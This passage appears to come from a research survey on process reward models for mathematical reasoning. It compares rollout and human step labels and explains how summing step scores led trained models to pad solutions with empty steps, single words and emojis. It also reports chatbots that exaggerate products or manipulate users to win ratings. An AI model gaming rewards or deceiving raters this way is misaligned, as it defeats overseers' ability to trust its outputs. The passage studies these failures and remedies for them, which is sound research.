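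Both teams tested their PRMs on ProcessBench, where the task is to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so a PRM that marks every step correct scores zero. The two-stage correction by Xie and colleagues raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 57.4. Ding and colleagues reached 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 of a PRM with the same base model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. On average, a PRM trained on rollout labels can therefore find errors about as well as one trained on human labels, but only after researchers adjust the rollout labels to match judgments of validity more closely.

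### Where the two signals agree

The best early evidence of agreement comes from grade-school problems. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model using only final answers, labeling every step of a solution "correct" if the final answer was right and "incorrect" if it was wrong. A model trained this way learns to estimate V. Its predictions matched human labels on 85% of 913 steps. They matched the final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

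Part of the explanation is that outcome labels are unpredictable early in a solution. If a solution opens with three good lines and then goes wrong, those lines carry the label "incorrect", but a reward model given only those lines cannot predict the error and will tend to rate them well, as a person would. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers found similar results when they looked only at the last step, where nothing remains to be predicted. They suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for a model than working out the answer itself and checking it.

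The two kinds of reward model also chose solutions about equally well on these problems. When the outcome-trained model picked from 96 samples, 14.8% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% for a PRM trained on human step labels. However, the two models were not fully independent, because the team had so few human labels that it built the PRM by slightly adjusting the outcome-trained model.

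On harder problems and with far more labels, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for human judgments. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Their PRM picked the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained model and 69.6% for a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. It also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for the vote. On the three Advanced Placement exams in that set, the outcome-trained model did worse than the vote.

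In this comparison, the outcome-trained model learned from about ten times as many solutions as the PRM did. Its solutions were sampled at random, while the PRM's were chosen because earlier versions of the PRM had wrongly rated them highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which three kinds of reward model trained on the same solutions, using either step labels, a verdict on the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. The model trained on step labels performed best at every size of training set. The large PRM supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution verdicts because human labels would have cost too much, so this test shows the value of imitated approval, not of new human judgments.

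It also found that whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM were better training data than final-answer checks. The researchers attribute this to the PRM's ability to reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. So judgments of the reasoning helped the smaller models pick right answers, even when those judgments didn't show where an error was.

These results show that approval is informative about success, but they are weaker evidence about the usefulness of single steps, since empty steps do little harm in a finished solution. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage over the outcome-trained model to easier credit assignment, because the human labels show where each incorrect solution went wrong. The advantage does not prove that people judge V better than rollouts do.

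### Choosing answers and finding errors

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label more directly. They trained separate PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, using labels from rollouts, from a larger language model acting as judge, or from people. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, averaging the best-of-8 results over seven sets of problems.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
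|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Model judge, on the same 860,000 solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Majority vote, no PRM | none | 66.2 | not applicable |

Excluding the Math-Shepherd data, the PRMs that chose more correct answers were worse at finding errors. The PRM trained on rollouts was the best at choosing correct answers and the worst at finding errors. The opposite was true of the PRM trained on human labels, which used less than a third of the data.

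The best-of-8 half of this reversal is weak. The gap is only one point, and most of it comes from one problem set, Minerva Math, where the rollout-trained PRM scored 41.9% and the human-trained one 37.1%. On the other six sets, the average gap is about 0.4 points. Math-Shepherd, which also uses rollouts, scored below the human-trained PRM. None of the PRMs beat a majority vote, which doesn't use the reasoning. But when Ding and colleagues retested the human-trained PRM on four problem sets, scoring each solution by its weakest step, it slightly beat the vote, 69.3% to 68.7%.

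The scoring method also put the rollout-trained PRMs at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores together, as Lightman and colleagues had done. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct, but less sense if each score is an estimate of V, because V after the last step already reflects all the earlier steps. Suppose two solutions to the odd-number sum both end at V = 0.98, but one opens with the harmless remark that all the terms are odd, after which V = 0.60. The product is 0.98 for the shorter solution and 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.59 for the other. The rollout-trained PRMs chose better when the team used only the last score, while the other PRMs did better with the product or the minimum. The main comparison therefore probably understates how well rollout labels can select answers.

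The gap in finding errors is far larger, at 16.4 points, but the labels are for different solutions. People labelled solutions from OpenAI's models, while the rollout labels are for solutions from Qwen models. The cleanest comparison in the table is between rollouts and the model judge, since both labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The judge leads by 6.4 points in finding errors and trails by 0.6 in choosing answers. These differences run in the same direction as those with human labels, which suggests that a model learns different things from judgments of steps than from estimates of V. The judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was, or that there was none, in only about 40% of the solutions, and the team used this agreement to filter its training data.

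Later work has found the same difficulty with labels that do not come from judging steps. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step annotations, had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The strongest system in that comparison was a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the filtered data.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the best-of-8 test, which rewards choosing a solution with the right answer even if a step is flawed. A PRM that detects the flaw gives the solution a low score and may choose one with a wrong answer instead, so a PRM that misses the flaw can do better on the test. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a flawed step. Averaged over its four problem sets, the PRM trained on human labels found the first error in 38.2% of them, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd's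 rollout labels found it in 3.8%.

Some process reward models (PRMs) may score solutions based on little more than the final answer. In four publicly released PRMs, the lowest score in a solution fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time. The lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen.

Lee and Hockenmaier used the results from Zhang and colleagues to measure how closely the two abilities correlate across many PRMs and other reward models. They report an R² of 0.69, meaning that differences in one score account for 69% of the variation in the other. This apparently strong agreement doesn't contradict the reversal, because the models differ in size and training, and a larger or better-trained model tends to do well on both tests. Changing the labels while keeping the same base model can still improve one ability at the expense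 of the other. The calculation also compares whole reward models rather than individual steps, so an R² of 0.69 does not mean that people and rollouts agree about 69% of steps.

### Agreement weakens on harder problems

The clearest pattern in these results is lost when easy and hard problems are averaged together. The next table shows the share of correct-answer solutions in which people found a wrong step, as reported in the original *ProcessBench* paper, and the F1 of three PRMs with the same base model. Zhang and colleagues trained the first and third PRMs, and Ding and colleagues trained the second.

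| Problem set | Correct answers with a wrong step | F1, rollout labels | F1, corrected rollout labels | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 74.0 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 47.3 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% | 19.4 | 45.9 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 19.8 | 44.2 | 44.3 |

On grade-school problems, a right answer nearly always comes with sound steps, and a process reward model (PRM) trained on rollout labels finds errors better than one trained on human labels. The human labels were all for competition problems, which may have made that PRM less accurate on grade-school ones. On olympiad problems, PRMs trained on uncorrected rollout labels are very poor at finding errors, while the PRM trained on human labels still does reasonably well, even though the problems it was trained on were all easier.

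Both effects of the continuing model contribute to this. On hard problems, that model often fails after good steps, so a PRM trained on its results learns to give sound reasoning low scores. The rollout-trained PRM accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-trained one. Corrected labels helped with finding errors but did little to fix this problem, as the PRM from Ding and colleagues still accepted only 47.8%. The other effect is that more of the right answers on hard problems follow a wrong step, so more wrong steps get credit.

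The 51.8% for Omni-MATH is the share of 500 correct-answer solutions that contained at least one wrong step. Models available in 2024 wrote those solutions, and newer models may make fewer such errors. But the share of flawed solutions rose with problem difficulty for all the models that wrote them, and Zhang and colleagues saw the same rise when they had people check correct-answer solutions from a single Qwen model. For problems at the level of Omni-MATH, a rule that kept only fully approved solutions would throw away about half of the correct answers.

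These comparisons also leave out the steps where approval and usefulness could disagree most. ProcessBench stops at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one that their rollouts marked as wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues justify stopping there on the grounds that the meaning of "correct" becomes unclear once a solution contains a mistake. But stopping there also leaves out any later steps that repair the mistake, which could be among the most useful in the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing ways of scoring steps do not suit the long traces of recent reasoning models, which hesitate, backtrack and correct themselves.

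The comparisons also don't test usefulness in the strict sense, because the rollout labels measure V after a step, not the change in V. An empty remark in an easy problem can get a good label from rollouts, and from people too if neutral counts as positive. It then raises the measured agreement even though it did nothing to help solve the problem. Agreement between approval and the change in V could therefore be lower than any of these figures.

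Approval and usefulness may agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues expected this in 2022, arguing that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. The ProcessBench results support that argument for grade-school problems but much less for olympiad ones. In other kinds of work, conduct that people would reject may help to get a good result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that receives higher satisfaction ratings because it manipulates its users, which makes the ratings a poor guide to what people would approve. They also mention the layout of computer chips, where a program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished design, but only an expert could judge the individual decisions. Most people's approval of those decisions would therefore be a poor guide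 to the result.

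## Can people tell in advance which steps will help?

People who approve a reasoning step may also be guessing that it will lead to the right answer, not just checking it for errors. PRM800K's labellers, for example, gave the top label to steps that looked like progress. Such guesses are only useful if people are good at predicting what the model will do next.

### Which sentence made the difference?

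*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell how one sentence in a reasoning trace affects a later one. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, each wrote traces for 15 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time, left the others in place and had the model write a later "target" sentence again. They turned off random sampling, so any change came from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new target sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as having influenced the target if the rating was 2 or less, and as having had no influence if it was 8 or more.

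The results were turned into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, it also gave the opening words of the sentence the model wrote instead. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered all 50 questions, and the top half earned a bonus.

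Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on the question made no detectable difference. Participants often agreed with one another. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants picked the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of them. (The paper's results section gives this as 40%, but its abstract gives 42%.) Accuracy was 37.8% on traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, below chance, on those by Qwen-3.

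In one question, DeepSeek-R1 had calculated the price of 16 glasses when every second glass is cheaper. It reached the correct total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This doubt depended on the first words of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to stating the total. At least half the participants thought the doubt depended on the line that worked out the discounted price. They were probably looking for a logical connection, while the opening words may only have set a hesitant tone.

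This is weak evidence about whether people can recognise useful steps, because the test measured influence on the wording of one later sentence, not on the answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, so V was probably close to 1 throughout and hardly any sentence could have raised it. Someone who failed the test might still recognise the decisive step in a hard problem. But one way to forecast V is to imagine how the model will continue, and the participants were poor at that even with a hint and for a single sentence of easy mathematics.

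### Praise that depends on the learner's habits

Experiments with simulated animals and vehicles suggest that people have better foresight. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every move, they set a slider between −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats).

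The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the long route, so all participants judged the same first move.

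If people judge a move by its advantage, they should compare it with what the dog would usually have done. The table's second column gives the sign this rule predicts.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the first move on the long route | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the same move that the others tended to criticize. A fixed standard of correctness would not produce this difference, but we would expect it if people were judging usefulness.

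Participants' feedback only partly matched the advantage, though. A dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet participants punished it, and their feedback did not differ significantly between the "alright" and "good" conditions. They seem to have given credit for improvement over bad behaviour while also expecting the dog to find the best route eventually.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that advantage also explains how good trainers behave. Good trainers praise an action less as the learner adopts it, because V before the action rises towards V after it. They react most strongly to the largest improvements, and they may reward a mediocre action at first, then criticise it once the learner can do better. The researchers built an algorithm called COACH that uses a trainer's feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and used it to teach a small robot five behaviours. Earlier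 systems treated praise as reward to be accumulated, which could lead a learner to repeat a cycle of praised actions.

### Preferences that count what comes next

People also seem to look ahead when they compare two short stretches of behaviour. The standard assumption in learning from such comparisons is that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people also consider where each stretch starts and ends. When actions have predictable results, their score for a stretch is

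score = reward collected + V*(end) − V*(start),

where V* is the most reward that a perfect player could still collect from that position. This score is the total advantage of the moves, measured against perfect play. Suppose a vehicle pays 1 for every move until it reaches its destination. Two moves towards the destination and two moves away from it both collect −2. The first pair scores 0 because the destination is now two moves closer, and the second scores −4.

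To compare the two models, the researchers taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid with a destination, coins, roadblocks and sheep to avoid. The participants then chose between pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted these choices using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. The standard model had a loss of 0.62 and the advantage model 0.57, equivalent to giving the chosen drive a 54% and a 57% chance every time. The advantage model was better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

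A second analysis gives stronger evidence of foresight. Among pairs of drives with the same difference in reward collected, people still tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so they were responding to something that had not happened yet. The researchers had designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most positions. Many mathematics problems are similar in this way.

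Perfect play is an awkward standard for written reasoning, however. A perfect solver would always recover from the miscount in the odd-number sum, so the miscount would score zero. So would almost any other mistake that a solver can still correct, unless extra length lowers the score. To judge whether a step would help a real model, a labeller would have to know the model's habits, as the dog trainers did.

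A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens if people's choices express advantage but the learning algorithm treats them as expressing reward. It proves that the mistake is harmless if the algorithm learns the advantage exactly. The best action in every position then scores zero and all others score less, so the learner can take the best-scoring action each time. The paper also shows that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences can be read as learning an advantage. This is a new interpretation of the algorithm and does not test whether the people who rate chatbots forecast well.

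### Looking ahead with mistaken beliefs

People can look ahead and still predict wrongly. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model this by replacing the perfect player's V* with the judge's own beliefs about future reward. A judge who is sure that a line of algebra will simplify the problem will approve it, whether or not it does. People consider the future under both models, so evidence that they do so doesn't show that they predict it correctly.

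How far people look ahead also depends on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, reused the delivery task to try to steer people towards one preference model or the other. Showing the relevant score beside each drive shifted participants' choices towards that model, even though nobody told them to use the score. Teaching people to calculate the score also worked, and rewording the question had an effect in some settings.

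But people who had learned to judge by advantage in the delivery task did not carry the habit over to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards, while people who had learned just to add up the reward did. The researchers suspect that learning the harder method and then a new task tired participants out. If so, it would be hard to train labellers to judge progress in every kind of problem they see, and easier to train them to look for errors.

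### Experts forecasting which ideas will work

Researchers choosing between untested ideas are more like a labeller judging the first step of a hard proof than like the participants in the grid tasks, who could see the whole map.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts descriptions of two competing methods and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The methods and results came from published papers, and the researchers excluded a prediction if the expert had read about both methods. Twenty-five specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, made 222 predictions about 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each prediction.

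The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin flip. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but the researchers identified the best experts from their results on the same pairs, so that figure is inflated. With only 45 pairs, the majority vote's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so the experts may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect. They also seem to have treated mathematical complexity as a sign of a better idea, since they often chose wrongly when the more complex idea was the worse one.

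Wen and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Because each person's vote counts towards the majority, even five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts were inaccurate, and they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives a clearer case of experts who agree and are wrong. Fifteen experts in website design predicted the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. Their high-confidence predictions were right about as often (49.3%). Yet they agreed with each other well above chance, with an average kappa of 0.53 between two experts.

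Since the experts' votes were correlated, adding more experts added little information. With n judges and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the number of independent opinions is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 15 experts and the measured correlation of 0.54, this gives about 1.8. The paper attributes the shared errors to folk wisdom about what makes a page effective. Step labelling could have the same problem, because screening labellers by agreement cannot reveal a mistaken belief they all share about which steps lead to answers.

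In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out. Human experts had proposed 19 of the ideas, and a language model had proposed the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers had already scored the proposals from 1 to 10, and a new group scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

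| Source of ideas | Expected effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall score, before | Overall score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers clearly preferred the model's ideas to the human ones. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher, although the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. Across individual ideas, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. The average score for human ideas stayed stable, but this doesn't show that reviewers could tell which of them would succeed, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

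The written reviews help explain the drop. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and then asked how interesting that would be. One of them wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method beat simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first group had almost entirely overlooked. Some of the drop might have come from changes to the plans, since the people carrying out six of the model's ideas replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but the conclusions were the same without those six.

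The scores after the experiments are still opinions, and all the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models. Even so, the reviewers were most overoptimistic about proposals written by a model, which matters for step labelling because labellers also read text written by models. Such text may seem promising more often than it is.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

People's forecasts can also be wrong because the text they are judging changes what they expect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The user has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the products' features. If the user rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the rating reflects what they expect of the purchase. A chatbot trained on those ratings can score well by making the products sound better than they are.

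The researchers use "foresight value" to mean the value a person expects after the conversation. Their alternative is "hindsight value", which the judge assigns after seeing what happened to the shopper. In training, they had a language model play the shoppers and judges and simulate the outcomes. The simulation does not have to be perfectly accurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating as long as its claims cannot affect the simulated outcome.

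They then tested two versions of the same chatbot on 200 real people, one trained on immediate feedback and one on feedback given after the simulated outcome. Participants rated the conversation from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning whether anything they had bought met the requirement. Utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1.

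| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Average utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost identical immediate ratings, although one chatbot left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The researchers found no significant correlation between immediate rating and utility among that chatbot's users, but they did find one among users of the other. The two groups were similar and did the same task, so how reliably people could foresee the outcome depended on how honest the text was.

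Mathematical steps are easier to check than a salesperson's claims because the evidence is usually on the page. But a line such as "this substitution will make the problem much simpler" is a claim about steps the labeller cannot yet see, and training on approval would encourage more lines like it. Showing labellers a continuation before they rate the step would remove some of that encouragement, but it could introduce outcome bias. A single continuation of a partial proof can succeed by luck, which might make a bad step look good, whereas in the shopping task the product either had the feature or did not.

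### When is foresight likely to be reliable?

People did best in the dog and delivery tasks, which had simple rules and short horizons. Participants learned the rules beforehand and saw the consequences of moves within seconds. Predicting research results is much harder, since a project takes months and each researcher completes few of them. It is plausible that foresight is reliable when the task is familiar, the horizon is short and feedback is quick, but this remains a conjecture because none of these studies varied the three conditions separately. The tasks also differed in what counted as success. The grid experiments showed that people take the future into account in their judgments, while the research and website studies scored predictions against real results.

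Familiarity has the most direct theoretical support as a factor in whether people can tell which steps will help. Knox and colleagues note that their model assumes people can recognise good moves, which will be less true where they have less expertise. But specialists did not reliably predict research results despite their expertise. Readers in the test by Levy and colleagues did not reliably predict what would change either, even though they only had to look one sentence ahead.

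The evidence on whether feedback improves forecasts is mixed. A/B tests usually produce results within weeks, much sooner than research projects do, yet the website experts still predicted them no better than chance. But when Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons of research ideas, its accuracy on new ones rose from about 52% to 77%. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, their full system, which also searched earlier papers, was right 64.4% of the time. The descriptions therefore contained clues to the result that the experts had missed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since provided 11,488 pairs of ideas with measured results for the same kind of training. Nobody has shown that people would improve as much if they could see thousands of outcomes.

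Another condition, knowing how the learner behaves, may matter more for step labelling. The dog trainers had watched their dog's habits before they judged it. A mathematician who labels steps knows what would help another mathematician, but may not know which calculations the model gets wrong or how often it detects its own mistakes. General exposure to reasoning traces does not seem to provide this knowledge. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the 68 of 80 participants who had seen such traces before did no better than the rest.

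In a simple, direct test, labellers would see a partial solution and guess how many of 16 continuations will reach the right answer, once before a step is added and once after. Researchers would then sample the continuations and compare the results with the guesses. None of these experiments did this, so for now the best guess is that labellers forecast well only when a model solves problems much as they would. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes using an overseer's foresight as a reward, gives an extreme example from the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder, and they understood that it was brilliant only after the game.

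## When does rewarding approved steps produce readable reasoning that gets nowhere?

A solution can consist entirely of acceptable steps and still not advance. Lightman and colleagues saw this in the first phase of work on PRM800K, which produced about 40,000 of its labels. For each step of a solution, the model generated several versions and a labeller rated them. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive version, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every version was negative, the labeller could write a replacement. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress".

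In this procedure, labellers moved the solution forward whenever they saw a way to, so a long run of neutral steps means the model kept producing nothing better. Filtering out bad steps doesn't help then. Most solutions from this phase ended in a correct answer, so the stalling seems to have mostly wasted time. For the second phase, the researchers had the model write whole solutions in advance. This meant labellers no longer had to wait, but it didn't change how the model reasoned.

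Nobody had trained the model to produce those neutral steps, but training against step scores can encourage them. Three faults can cause this, and each needs a different fix: the rule for combining the scores may reward length, the labels may not record progress, or the PRM may score the steps incorrectly.

### Accuracy falls while the reward climbs

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved 24.9% of them before this training and 30.6% after training with a reward for right answers alone. When the reward also included a PRM's score for every step, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and got worse after that.

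The solutions grew longer and split into more and more steps. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …, the trained model began with fragments such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored well above 0.9. It ended with steps of one word or an emoji. The total reward was 146.42, and no step can score above 1, so the solution must have had at least 147 steps.

The PRM rated the emoji and single words as poor steps, scoring them only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still raised the total because its score was above zero. Gao and colleagues gave 5 points for a right answer, so 42 empty steps at 0.12 each would earn more than a right answer.

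The team used hard labels from rollouts, as in Math-Shepherd, rather than people's approval. An empty line early in an easy problem therefore usually counted as correct.

Human labels can lead to the same failure. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, a failure they call "only thinking, not solving". By update 80, average accuracy on five sets of competition problems had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

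In one of their traces, the model had to rotate a complex number about a point. It wrote three planning steps, then six calculation steps, several of them wrong. This PRM's scores can be negative, so mistakes do lower the total reward. In reinforcement learning, a step normally gets credit for its own reward and all the reward that comes after it. The planning steps therefore got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six calculation steps got negative credit, between −0.17 and −1.24. An update on this trace would make the model plan more and calculate less. The model would have received a higher total reward by stopping after the planning steps, 2.71 compared with 2.54 for the whole trace.

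### What twenty restatements earn

Suppose a model solves a problem in five steps, the PRM gives each step 0.9, and a right answer adds 1. The reward is 5 × 0.9 + 1 = 5.5. If the model instead restates those five steps in twenty more that also score 0.9, and then gives a wrong answer, the reward is 25 × 0.9 = 22.5.

If a right answer is worth 5, as it was for Gao and colleagues, the response with the right answer still scores only 9.5, against 22.5 for the one with twenty restatements. A right answer would have to be worth more than 18 to outweigh the restatements, and the model could then write more of them. The next table gives the total for the steps, without the reward for the answer, under several rules for combining scores.

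| Rule | Five steps | The same five and twenty restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the step scores removes the reward for length itself, but padding still raises the average if it scores higher than the real steps. If the restatements score 0.98 each, they raise the average from 0.90 to 0.96. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution in several ways, and repeating its last sentence enough times gave it a higher average than the original. Padding could also raise the score when there was a penalty for each step.

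If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, padding doesn't change it as long as no added step scores below that minimum. If the score is the product of the step scores, padding lowers it, but so does any other added length. At 0.98 per step, a faultless solution scores 0.90 after five steps and 0.60 after 25, so a careful solution scores lower than one that skips the explanation. Lightman and colleagues noticed this bias but found that it hardly mattered when they were choosing among finished solutions. Using the minimum instead of the product lowered their PRM's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

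In training, the choice matters far more. *Stop Summation* replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and the steps after it get nothing. In practice the researchers approximated this by multiplying each score by a weight before adding:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T),

where rᵢ is the PRM's score for step i and T is a constant. With T = 0.1, which they used in training, a step that scores 0.2 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores 0.9, so the lowest score decides nearly everything. For the rotation problem they illustrated the method with a milder weighting, T = 1. All nine steps then had negative credit, and the first wrong calculation had the most.

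With this change, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Average accuracy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding right answers alone, and on one test set the model reached the same accuracy as that training in about 30% as many updates. The PRM and its labels were the same as before, so adding up the scores must have caused the early collapse. The older paper *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* also found that the rule for combining scores was critical. Its PRM rewards raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on MATH.

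### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies of their own. Clip sets a threshold η and gives each step

Clip reward = min(score − η, 0).

With η = 0.9, every step in the example gets a reward of 0, so padding adds nothing. With a higher threshold, each extra step slightly lowers the total reward. But Clip can only penalize low scores. In the odd-number sum, the step that counts the terms and the remark that they are all odd would both get 0 if they scored above the threshold, although only the count helps find the sum.

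Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the step after it:

Delta reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1.

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for the answer. When these rewards are added together, every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the score of the first step, 0.9 in the example, whether the trace has five steps or 25.

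The credit for a single step, counting all the rewards from that point on, also reduces to the step's own score plus the reward for the answer, so later padding adds nothing to it. A safe step can still have an advantage over a risky one. Suppose a restatement scores 0.95, a difficult calculation scores 0.80, and a right answer earns 5 points. The calculation gets more credit on average only if it leaves the model's chance of success more than 3 percentage points higher than the restatement does, because the 0.15 gap in scores equals 5 × 0.03. That is a small gain for a step that matters, but the required gain would be larger if right answers earned less.

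Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, against 30.6% when only right answers were rewarded. The researchers then tried the combination on six models. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, it raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points on five of them and lowered it by 0.4 on the other. Clip and Delta clearly prevented the damage, but the step scores then added little beyond what checking the answer provided.

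### The shaping theorem

Researchers knew about this kind of failure long before they trained language models this way. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that got extra reward for riding towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

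Let the potential Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The theorem says that one can add

F = γΦ(state after) − Φ(state before)

to the reward for every action without changing which policy is best. Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For written solutions it is often 1, and the proof is then short. Along a trace, each potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves Φ(end) − Φ(start). All solutions to a problem start from the same text. If Φ is zero for every finished trace, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(start) whatever the model writes, and adding the same number to every trace cannot change which one is best. The argument also works from any halfway point s, where every possible continuation gets −Φ(s).

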